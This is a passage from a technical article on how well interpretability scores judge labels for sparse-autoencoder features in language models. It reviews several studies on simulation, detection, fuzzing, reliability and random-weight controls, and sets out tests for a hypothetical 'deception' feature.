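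They turned this into two checks on scoring measures. One removes half of the correct concept labels at random, to imitate a description that is too specific. The other adds labels where the concept is absent, to imitate one that is too general. A usable measure should give a clearly lower score each time. Only five of 18 measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates.

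So the formulas behind simulation and purity are sound. But Pearson correlation failed when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on a mixture of top and random examples, as researchers normally do in simulation. AUC also failed. They note that passing is only a minimum requirement.

### Starting from the label

A researcher can instead start with the label, write or find texts that fit it, and check whether the feature fires on them. This test includes texts that fit the label whether or not the feature fires on them, so it counts the cases the feature misses.

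#### Huang and colleagues' test of neurons

Huang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They sampled 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them among the best 0.6% of labelled neurons. To test whether each neuron fired on text that fit its label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. They checked these sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. To test the reverse, they searched a corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label.

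On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their labels (sensitivity), and only 50% of the text on which they fired fit the label (precision). Huang and colleagues use these two terms the other way round. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired labels and neurons. Within this group, a higher simulation score didn't predict a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1).

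Some of the errors closely resemble a feature failing to fire on its concept's name. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Another, whose label began with "the word 'most'", fired on that word in a sentence about "most people" but not in one about "the most talented artist".

These were single neurons in a 2019 model, so the figures shouldn't be applied to SAE features, which are usually easier to interpret. But it still matters that labels with excellent simulation scores did poorly when the test started from the label.

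The test also works less well for abstract labels. A list of words that fit "deception" would probably include "lie", "fraud" and "deception" itself, and a sentence built around one of these may mention deceit without describing anyone being deceived. If the feature did not fire on that sentence, the test would count an error, even if the feature responds perfectly to people deceiving each other.

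Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels predicted what the neurons do in the model. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. They replaced some neurons' activations with their values on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, swapping a chosen percentage of the neurons.

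On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked better than choosing at random, but far worse than choosing them by how closely their activations followed the relevant words. The neurons could affect the answers, but the labels poorly predicted which ones would. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough.

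#### Generated images

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, applied the same idea to models that classify images. They gave each neuron's label to an image generator and compared the neuron's activations on the new images with its activations on ordinary photographs. Their main score is the AUC, which here is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than an ordinary one does. They also report the mean activation difference:

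$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean on generated images} - \text{mean on control images}}{\text{standard deviation on control images}}$$

To check their scoring method, they used output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each one stands for a class such as "coffee mug". In four models, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three methods for labelling neurons inside the models, and one method's average score was no higher than 0.65 in any model. It often produced abstract labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard to turn into an image. A low score can therefore result from the image generator's limitations, although a label that nobody can illustrate probably isn't very useful. Researchers still use the scoring method. *LINE* (2026), which proposes a new way to label neurons in image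 models, describes it as a benchmark.

If the invented deception feature fired on 19% of texts generated from its label and almost never on control texts, its AUC would be about 0.60, close to the 0.5 expected from a random label. If every firing had the same strength, its MAD would be about 13, a high score compared with the averages of 6.5 to 13.1 for the correct labels of output neurons. MAD would be this high because the formula divides by the standard deviation on the control texts, which is tiny for a feature that hardly ever fires. MAD is one of the measures that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks, and it is especially unsuitable for SAE features.

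Testing with images also avoids a problem with text, which can either contain an instance of a concept or only discuss it. A generated picture of a coffee mug is an instance because it shows a coffee mug, but a language model given the label "deception" can write a story in which somebody lies or an essay about lying.

#### Clarity

In 2024, EleutherAI asked a language model to write ten texts from each of 300 labels for features of an SAE on GPT-2. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the ten texts made the feature fire. EleutherAI couldn't tell whether the labels had left out necessary context or the language model had written poor texts.

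Puri and colleagues made a similar test part of FADE and called it *clarity*. A language model writes texts from the label, and software compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random passages from a natural corpus. Let $P$ be the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation. Clarity is then

$$|2P - 1|$$

The published formula counts only pairs in which one activation is strictly higher, but SAE features are zero on most texts, so many pairs are ties. A tie should count as half, because otherwise a feature that stayed at zero on every text would have $P = 0$ and a perfect clarity of 1.

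With ties counted as half, clarity has a simple meaning for a sparse feature. Suppose that the feature fires on a share $s$ of the written texts and never on the random ones. Then

$$P = s + \frac{1 - s}{2}, \qquad |2P - 1| = s$$

Clarity is then the feature's sensitivity on the written texts. The invented feature would have a clarity of 0.19 if those texts resemble the deceptive windows in the corpus, but it scores 0.975 on detection.

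FADE has two measures besides clarity and purity. One is *responsiveness*, which applies the clarity formula to the rated passages used for purity. It measures how well the activations separate passages with the concept from passages without it. The invented feature would score about 0.95 on the usual kind of sample.

*Faithfulness* measures whether the feature makes the model write about the concept. Researchers multiply the feature's activation by several different factors while the model continues a text, and another model judges how many continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share when the feature is set to zero and $R_{max}$ is the highest share at any setting, faithfulness is

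$$\frac{\max(R_{max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If 10% of continuations express the concept with the feature at zero and 28% do at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18/0.90, or 0.20.

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, in SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. They compared Neuronpedia's labels with labels from their own pipeline, which also works from top examples.

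| Labels | SAE features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Clarity is lower than responsiveness and purity in every row, and it falls the most as the SAE gets wider. Responsiveness and purity depend on natural passages selected by activation, so we would expect this pattern if many features don't fire on much of what their labels cover.

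Puri and colleagues also found a group of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. They attribute this to the labels. For example, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" was labeled "belt". The label looks good on natural text because the passages on which the feature fires contain the word, and random passages rarely do. But the label is too broad, so texts written from it will mostly be about belts that people wear, and the feature doesn't fire on those.

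Faulty labels can't fully explain the scores of every feature in the group, though. The invented deception feature has the same scores, about 0.19 for clarity and 0.95 for the other two, even though its label could be right. Better labels raised average clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 in the smaller SAE and from 0.29 to 0.46 in the larger one, so faulty labels caused at least that much of the shortfall. The rest could come from labels that are still wrong, features that miss cases or poorly written texts. Tian and colleagues' test, which measures sensitivity without a label, can't show which of these is responsible, because its texts imitate passages on which the feature already fires.

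### A zero on the name

Suppose now that the deception feature stays at zero whenever the word "deception" appears. The table shows how that would affect each score.

| Test | Texts it uses | Effect of zeros on "deception" |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Top and random passages | None, unless the word appears in one of them |
| Detection | Firing passages and random silent ones | Almost none |
| Fuzzing | Passages with marked tokens | None, unless the software happens to mark the word |
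| Purity and responsiveness | Natural passages chosen by activation | Almost none |
| Huang and colleagues' test | Sentences built around words that fit the label | A lower score if the list includes the word |
| Clarity | Texts written from the label | Depends on whether the writer produces instances or mentions |
| Faithfulness | The model's own continuations | None |

Simulation and fuzzing can sometimes reveal the problem because they work token by token. If a feature fires on "lied" but stays at zero on "deception" a few words later, a simulator that predicts a high activation on both words will score lower. For the drinks feature in Llama 3.1, a passage about a cup of coffee might also mention coffee beans, and the second "coffee" would lower its label's score. But this only works when the name appears in a passage where the feature fires elsewhere, so it can't help with a sentence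 like "The seminar was about deception", on which the feature doesn't fire at all.

Purity could miss that sentence even if it were in the sample. The rater might decide that it only partly expresses deception and give it a 1, and the procedure would then discard it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which tests labels written in a more structured language, follows the same rule in its version of FADE. The rule removes doubtful cases, but someone investigating a feature that doesn't fire on the concept's name needs to decide whether a mere mention counts as the concept.

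Clarity is the most useful of these scores for a feature that doesn't fire on its name, but a low value is consistent with all three readings. If the label is wrong, the written texts are about something the feature doesn't respond to. If the feature misses cases, some of the texts will be cases it misses. If the name is a poor test, clarity will be high when the writer produces stories about people lying to each other and low when it produces sentences about the word. A researcher can read the texts to see which kind the writer produced, or request each kind separately and compute two scores.

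An output feature can also have low clarity because it fires on the tokens before a word rather than on text about the concept. Faithfulness is the only FADE measure designed to test what a feature makes the model write. Puri and colleagues found that labels based on the tokens a feature promotes had higher average faithfulness than labels based on top examples (0.29 versus 0.21), but lower clarity (0.38 versus 0.57). A "say deception" feature could therefore score well on faithfulness and badly on clarity with the same label. But low faithfulness wouldn't show that a feature fails to detect deception, because a feature can respond reliably to a concept without making the model write about it.

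## How far the scores can be trusted

Texts on which a feature fails to fire barely affect its score on the usual tests. The tests should at least show whether a label fits the texts on which the feature does fire, which would help rule out a wrong label as the reason it fails to fire on others. But a label can also score highly for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

### Passing the test without the label

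In fuzzing, a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. Neuronpedia stores the results of many such tests, and Chen examined 1,001 of them, covering 500 random features from one SAE for GPT-2 small. The scorers were almost all Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, and their average balanced accuracy was 0.838. Chen then tried a rule that outputs "yes" if the token at the centre of the passage is marked and "no" otherwise. This rule uses neither the label nor the text, but its balanced accuracy was 0.979.

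The rule works because of how the software prepares the passages:

- When the feature fires on a passage, the software crops the passage around the strongest activation, so the peak is nearly always on the centre token. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which always includes the peak itself.
- When the feature doesn't fire, the software marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions. But it resets its random number generator each time, so it picks the same positions in every such passage, and these almost never include the centre.

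If somebody replaced the label "deception" with "kinds of cheese", the rule would get exactly the same score.

The figure of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction of the marks' positions, which Neuronpedia doesn't store. Chen rebuilt them from the public code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the silent passages were at truly random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the scorers in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

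A rule that only counts the marks doesn't have this weakness. The silent passages have more marks than the firing ones (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9), and this difference doesn't depend on where the marks are. Chen found similar cues in other test data:

| Test data | Cue | Rule without the label | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 features | Mark on the centre token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
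| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 features | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 12 Gemma 2 2B features | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current software, 50 GPT-2 features | Mark at one position in every silent passage | 0.978 | not tested |

A further problem was that EleutherAI's software had already given the explainer 10 of the 50 supposedly held-out test examples for each feature.

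Chen also proves a limit on any rule that uses only the marks:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + TV)$$

$TV$, the total variation distance, measures how much the marks on firing passages differ from those on silent ones. It is 0 if the marks have the same distribution in both and 1 if no pattern of marks occurs in both. Software could bring it to 0 by copying the marks for each silent passage from a random firing passage of the same length. Any rule that uses only the marks would then be expected to score 0.5, the same as guessing. Chen worked out this remedy but didn't build a test with it. Detection avoids the problem because its passages have no marks.

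### Whether the scorers used the shortcut

The data contain a shortcut, but the scorers didn't necessarily use it. Chen examined tests of 50 features by three language models, focusing on the few passages where relying on the centre mark would give the wrong answer. Each model accepted nine or ten of the 11 firing passages without a mark at the centre, a rate at least as high as the 69% to 79% for ordinary firing passages. The models also rejected all five silent passages with a mark at the centre.

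There is no sign that the models relied on the centre mark, although 16 passages per model is very little evidence. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. The models tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better, but this could be because features with sharp activations are easier to judge.

Neuronpedia's scores could therefore be valid. But a score of 0.838 doesn't show this by itself, because a rule that ignores the label scores higher. A more informative check is to shuffle the labels, giving the scorer the same passages with another feature's label. If the score stays high, it didn't come from the label.

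Chen ran this check on new passages of ordinary web text for 49 features. Each passage was 64 tokens long, and the peak could be anywhere in it. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, and the test was simulation. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right labels, and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. The best rule that always predicted the same position reached 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both models evidently used the labels. (These are correlations, so they can't be compared with the balanced accuracies above.)

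Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's own passages for the same features. The cropping may account for part of the drop to 0.331, but the new passages were also longer and had a different mix of firing and silent text. The features' ranking changed much less than the level of their scores, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In a test planned in advance, Chen couldn't show that the cropping changed the ranking.

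Simulation also has a shortcut, because a scorer can do well by recognising which passages are top examples and which are random, even if it can't predict which tokens the neuron fires on. Chen calculated the score of a predictor given only each passage's average activation. Across 400 GPT-2 XL neurons in OpenAI's data, this predictor averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published predictions averaged 0.160. On the new web passages, by contrast, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from predicting which tokens within a passage had higher activations.

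However, shuffling the labels is an easy test to pass, because it shows only that a label is better than one for an unrelated feature. "Web development instructions" would probably score higher than "kinds of cheese" as a label for the Dart feature, even though the label would be wrong about most of what it covers.

### Scoring the same feature again

A score should also stay roughly the same when somebody repeats the test. To measure this, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC). Suppose that a researcher scores a set of features several times and changes one detail of the procedure each time. The scores vary partly because the features differ from each other, and partly because the same feature gets a different score each time. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from differences between features:

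$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within a feature is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which the researchers count as good. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. An estimate can be slightly negative if scores for the same feature differ as much as scores for different features.

They tested SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied four details:

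- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub)
- the draw, meaning which ten passages the software happened to pick from a feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label (the original or one of three paraphrases)

The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, followed by the one for Apertus-8B.

| Detail varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
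|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a label made little difference to its simulation and detection scores but changed its fuzzing scores a great deal. The low agreement between scores from different corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature for something in computer code may deserve a different score on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues report poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text.

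The most worrying result is that a score can depend on which ten strong examples the software picked. One Pythia feature got nearly the same label in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the label barely changed, the variation must have come from the test passages. The feature's detection score was 0.65 in every draw.

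The researchers also compared the ten highest-scoring features from one draw with the ten from another. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index (intersection over union) and compared it with the overlap of two random lists. For Pythia they had 239 features, so two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average.

| Overlap between draws, relative to chance | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
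|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Detection | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Purity | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Fuzzing | 6.2 | 4.5 |

A researcher who used simulation scores to pick the ten best features would get an almost entirely new list from each draw. Fuzzing did best here, with an overlap of 6.2 times chance, but its lists still shared only about two features out of ten. The paper calls fuzzing unreliable under every condition.

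Some of this instability may be specific to the study. The average simulation score for Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws, so the scores within a draw moved up or down together. The averages for Apertus ranged from −0.13 to 0.46, and the five draws ranked in the same order as for Pythia. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 120, which suggests that something in the procedure affected all features in a draw at once. Such a shift lowers the ICC but doesn't change which features score highest, so it can't explain why the top-ten lists overlapped so little.

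The paper describes its simulation test as token by token, but the printed prompt requires one number per text, so the results may not apply to ordinary simulation. Each detection score came from ten firing passages and ten silent ones, so one changed verdict moves it by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features within a draw. Scores from larger tests, such as those with the 200 passages that Paulo and colleagues used, should be more stable.

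The study measures whether a score can be repeated (reliability), not whether it measures the right thing (validity). A detection test would be perfectly reliable if it gave the invented deception feature the same high score every time, even though the feature misses most deception.

### One label for many features

A score can be repeatable and correct without showing which feature the label describes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier project. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features across both models and many layers.

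McCann measures how much uncertainty remains after somebody reads a label. If $n_a$ of the $N$ features have label $a$, the average uncertainty in bits is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

The result is 2.85 bits, which is the uncertainty in a choice between about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" contributes about a third of that total.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for SAEs in general. Many of the labels are about singular and plural nouns or verbs, so the features were much more alike than a random sample would be. A shared label also isn't necessarily an error, because plural nouns could have one feature in layer 3 and another in layer 10, and the same label would be right for both.

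Features with the same label can behave differently. The experts' notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific text and several languages, and some describe features that predict "are" or "were". Of the 70 features with such notes, 39 had a note with a qualification like "mostly" or "except". A database that keeps only the label loses this information, which matters when a feature doesn't fire on its concept's name. An SAE might have two features labelled "deception", one for people deceiving each other and one for the word itself, and only the second would fire on the seminar sentence.

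McCann proposes a score that would reveal the difference. A language model reads pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature in question and one that activates only a similar feature, and picks the one that fits the label better. For the two deception features, the texts could be the story of the car dealer and the seminar sentence. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5, and "people deceiving each other" should score much higher.

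McCann describes this score but does not run it, so it has not been tried in practice. It may also miss some of the most relevant features. McCann would select similar features by how often they fire in the same places, but a feature that has absorbed part of a general feature fires where the general one does not.

McCann's alternative, which takes less work, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too crude, because a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall below 0.01 even if the label were right for all 101 features that share it.

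### Features of a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether high scores show that a language model has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A model with random weights can't write a sentence, and there is no reason to think it represents deception. The researchers took 100 features at random from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

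In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels for the random versions scored about as well as those for the trained model. The researchers also ran the trained models on noise, replacing each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token appeared. The scores then fell to nearly chance, so the test doesn't give everything a high score.

This control suggests why the random models score well. Even with random weights, a model gives each word the same starting vector every time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. One feature of an untrained Pythia 6.9B fired on "papers" and was labeled as being about that word. The label is correct and should score well, but the feature reflects a regularity in the text, not anything the model learned about papers.

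Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, so the random models' features kept responding to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels.

An SAE trained on an untrained model could have a feature that fires every time the word "deception" appears, with an accurate label and an excellent score. Recognising the word doesn't require understanding deception, so firing on the name is weak evidence that a feature stands for the concept.

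However, in 2023 Bricken and others at Anthropic found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap between trained and random models among their smaller models. They claim only that an average score can't show whether SAEs learn more from a trained model than from a random one. They tested one family of models, and others may behave differently.

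### What to report with a score

Each of these problems suggests a control that researchers could report next to the score itself.

| Control | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Score the same passages with another feature's label | The score hardly falls |
| Label-free rules | Score the best rule that uses only positions, marks or the order of passages | The rule does as well as the scorer |
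| Random cropping | Cut passages so that the peak can be anywhere | The score is much lower than on centred passages |
| Repeated draws | Score the feature again on new samples | ICC below 0.5, or overlap of the top features below twice chance |
| Similar features | Compare texts that activate only this feature with texts that activate only a similar one | The label fits both equally well |
| Random weights | Repeat the whole procedure on a randomised model | The scores are about the same |

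Researchers who compute activations for new passages also need to include the start marker. When Chen left it out, the activations on Neuronpedia's passages had a median correlation of 0.08 with the stored values, compared with 0.98 when it was included. Van der Ben and colleagues ask authors to state the corpus, the number of examples and how they were chosen, the number of draws, and the exact explainer.

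The comparison with random weights helps evaluate an SAE as a whole but reveals very little about any one feature. For a single feature, a harder version of the shuffled-label check would help. It would replace the random label with a plausible rival, such as "money" for the invented deception feature. If both labels get similar scores on the same passages, a high score for "deception" is no reason to prefer it to "money".

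## How to test a feature that does not fire on its label's name

To find out why a feature does not fire on a name, a tester needs texts for which the three readings predict different results. Such texts are rare among passages chosen because the feature fires on them, so the tester has to write or collect new ones, and then examine the model's activations wherever the feature does not fire.

### Which texts to use

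For a feature labelled "deception", six kinds of text are useful.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| The bare name | "deception" |
| The name in an ordinary sentence | "The seminar was about deception." |
| An instance without the name | A dealer winds back an odometer before showing the car to a buyer. |
| A synonym or translation | "The seminar was about deceit." |
| A near-miss | A dealer tells a buyer the wrong mileage because the odometer is broken. |
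| Text just before the name | "The spy was a master of disguise and", with "deception" cut off |

The bare name is quickest to test, but the result means little on its own. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried to activate 1,850 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data. They succeeded with 576, and 423 of these fired on just the start marker followed by a single token. A feature can evidently fire on a lone token without firing on any ordinary text in a corpus.

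In a user study for *Semantic Regexes*, AI experts read a feature's label and wrote phrases they expected to activate it. One feature responds to days of the week in full sentences, but many of the experts typed a single word such as "Monday", which activated it only slightly.

Ordinary sentences should come from a corpus if possible, because sentences by one writer tend to follow the same pattern. The tester then separates sentences that only mention deception from those in which somebody deceives somebody. The tester can also check the word "deception" in a sentence that describes an instance of it, such as "The buyers discovered the deception when the engine failed". If the feature fires on the word there but not in the seminar sentence, it needs a context that describes deception. If it fires on the rest of the sentence but not on the word, a feature for the word may have absorbed the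 general one.

A good near-miss differs from an instance in one respect. The story about the broken odometer keeps the car, the sale and the false number, and removes only the intent to deceive. A feature that fires equally often on both versions probably tracks car sales or false statements.

For each text, the tester records the feature's highest activation and the token where it occurs, and counts the feature as firing if that activation exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. If the text ends just before the name, only the activation on the last token counts. The tester also measures how often the feature fires on unrelated texts.

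### What the model represents when the feature is silent

When the feature stays at zero on a deceptive story, it may have failed to detect the deceit, or the model may never have represented the deceit. A probe can help distinguish these cases. The tester trains the probe on activation vectors from other examples of deceit and from near-misses, checks it on held-out texts, and then applies it to the stories where the feature stayed at zero.

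What the probe detects depends on its training texts. If the positive examples all contain the word "deception", the probe can succeed by recognising the word, and it will then wrongly detect deception in the seminar sentence. Training on instances and matched near-misses prevents this shortcut from working. If the probe can't distinguish unseen instances from near-misses, its results on the silent texts can't be used as evidence.

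When the probe detects deceit in a text but the feature doesn't fire, the tester lists the other features that fire on that text and rarely fire on near-misses. If one of them fires on many of these texts, it may have absorbed the missing feature's role on them. As with the feature for "short", the tester then checks whether its decoder direction shares a component with the probe's, and whether removing that component changes what the model does.

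### An invented example

Suppose that a tester examines a new feature labelled "deception" and gets these results.

| Texts | Feature fires |
|---|---|
| The bare name, in five spellings | 0 of 5 |
| The name in sentences without any deceit | 0 of 50 |
| Instances without the name | 41 of 50 |
| Synonyms and translations in sentences without any deceit | 1 of 50 |
| Near-misses | 3 of 50 |
| Last token before the name | 0 of 50 |
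| Unrelated texts | 0 of 50 |

The difference between 41 instances and 3 near-misses is strong evidence that the feature tracks deceit and not something else the stories share. The feature also almost never fires on synonyms, so its failure to fire isn't specific to the word "deception".

The probe classifies 94% of unseen instances and near-misses correctly, and it detects deceit in only 1 of the 50 sentences that mention deception. The activations for those sentences contain little of what this feature tracks, so the name was a poor test of the feature. A better label would be "people deceiving each other".

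The name is a poor test of this feature, but the feature also misses nine instances, which need a separate explanation. The probe detects deceit in seven of them. Another feature fires on six of those seven, all about false insurance claims. If that feature also passes the checks on its direction and its effect, absorption explains most of the misses.

Other features would give other patterns.

| Result | Most likely diagnosis |
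|---|---|
| Zero on the bare name, but fires on it in ordinary sentences | The test was faulty: the word lacked context or a start marker |
| Fires on near-misses as often as on instances | The label is wrong |
| Fires on instances but not on mentions, and the probe finds no deceit in the mentions | The name is a poor test |
| Fires on "deceit" and on translations in ordinary sentences, but not on "deception" | The feature misses the name, perhaps because a feature for that word has absorbed it |
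| Misses instances in which the probe finds deceit | The feature misses cases, through absorption if another feature carries the information |
| Misses instances in which a good probe finds nothing | The model may not represent the deceit, so the SAE had little to recover |
| Fires mainly on the token before the name | It is probably an output feature, and "say deception" is a better label |
| Fires on almost none of the texts | The label is probably wrong, so the tester should return to the feature's own examples |

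These diagnoses can overlap, and the last one is the least certain. A feature might fire on none of the written stories because they are shorter or simpler than the passages in its top examples. Running a few of those top examples through the same software is a quick check.

### How much fifty zeros show

The feature fired on none of the 50 sentences that mention deception, but it might still fire on a few such sentences. If it fires on a share $p$ of them, the chance of getting 50 zeros is $(1 - p)^{50}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

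$$(1 - p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 6%. With no firings in $n$ sentences, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 sentences without a firing.

If the feature fires on none of fifty texts containing the name, that supports the claim that it usually fails to fire on the name, but doesn't show that the name has no effect on it. Its true firing rate on such texts could still be 6%, which would be about 300 times its usual rate if it fires on 0.02% of random text windows.

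The calculation also assumes that the sentences are independent. Testing 50 versions of "The seminar was about deception" that differ only in the first noun is close to testing one sentence 50 times. Repeating the bare name adds no information, because the activation is the same every time. The limit applies only to the kind of text the tester sampled, so 50 sentences from news reports show little about novels.

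The other counts are uncertain too. With 41 firings in 50 instances, the 95% interval for the feature's sensitivity runs from about 69% to 90%.

### The search for "reasoning" features

The closest published precedent for such tests is a study designed to disprove feature labels. Several groups had compared a language model's step-by-step reasoning with other text and called the features whose activation differed most "reasoning features". But step-by-step reasoning also contains many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that fires on one of those words would show a large difference too.

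Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- It keeps firing when somebody rewrites the reasoning in different words.

They used SAEs for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families, including a version of Llama trained to reason. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from general web text. They measured the separation with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

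#### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues then found the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They inserted three single tokens, short phrases, or tokens with the words that usually came before them. Depending on the combination, the insertions significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

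That range includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$, and it uses each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. In the three models in the main results, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8). Those are the clearest cases of features that detect particular words.

#### Counterexamples from a language model

The features that didn't respond to inserted tokens could still have responded to a style of writing. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of them with the help of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. Gemini saw a feature's strongest tokens and examples and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of test:

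1. Text without any reasoning that fits the proposal. This counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning examples.
2. Paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning examples that keep the reasoning but change the wording. These counted as false negatives if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had found three valid examples of each kind. None of the 248 features met the conditions for a genuine reasoning feature, and the study classified 236 of them as something else with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given".

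#### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that every reasoning text contains one fixed cue, with direction $v_1$ and strength $a$, and that the rest of the reasoning is spread over many other directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $g$ is a random vector of average length about 1 in a space with $k - 1$ dimensions, and $b$ is its strength. If the SAE has one feature for each direction, the sparsity penalty shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. With $a = b = 1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8. The other components have a typical size of 0.1, so about 95% of them fall below the cutoff of 0.2 and become zero.

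The information is lost here because it is spread too thinly, whereas in absorption a specific feature takes over from a general one. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation, since it assumes an ideal set of directions and doesn't describe how training finds them. If deception takes as many forms as reasoning does, an SAE could similarly learn features for common signs of deception, such as "secretly" or "pretended".

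#### How far the result goes

The study's stated limitations include testing only single features that earlier methods would have selected. Its results don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some part of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

The standard is also very demanding. A feature that fires on 90% of reasoning texts would be useful, but a persistent search could probably find three paraphrases it misses. The result of 0 out of 248 would be easier to interpret with a control, such as the same search on features whose labels nobody disputes. If those features also failed, the search would mainly show that no feature is perfect.

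A small steering test adds little evidence. Ma and colleagues amplified three of the top features in a Gemma 3 model, and none improved the model's results on two benchmarks. Amplifying one of them lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the intervention may simply have damaged the model's output.

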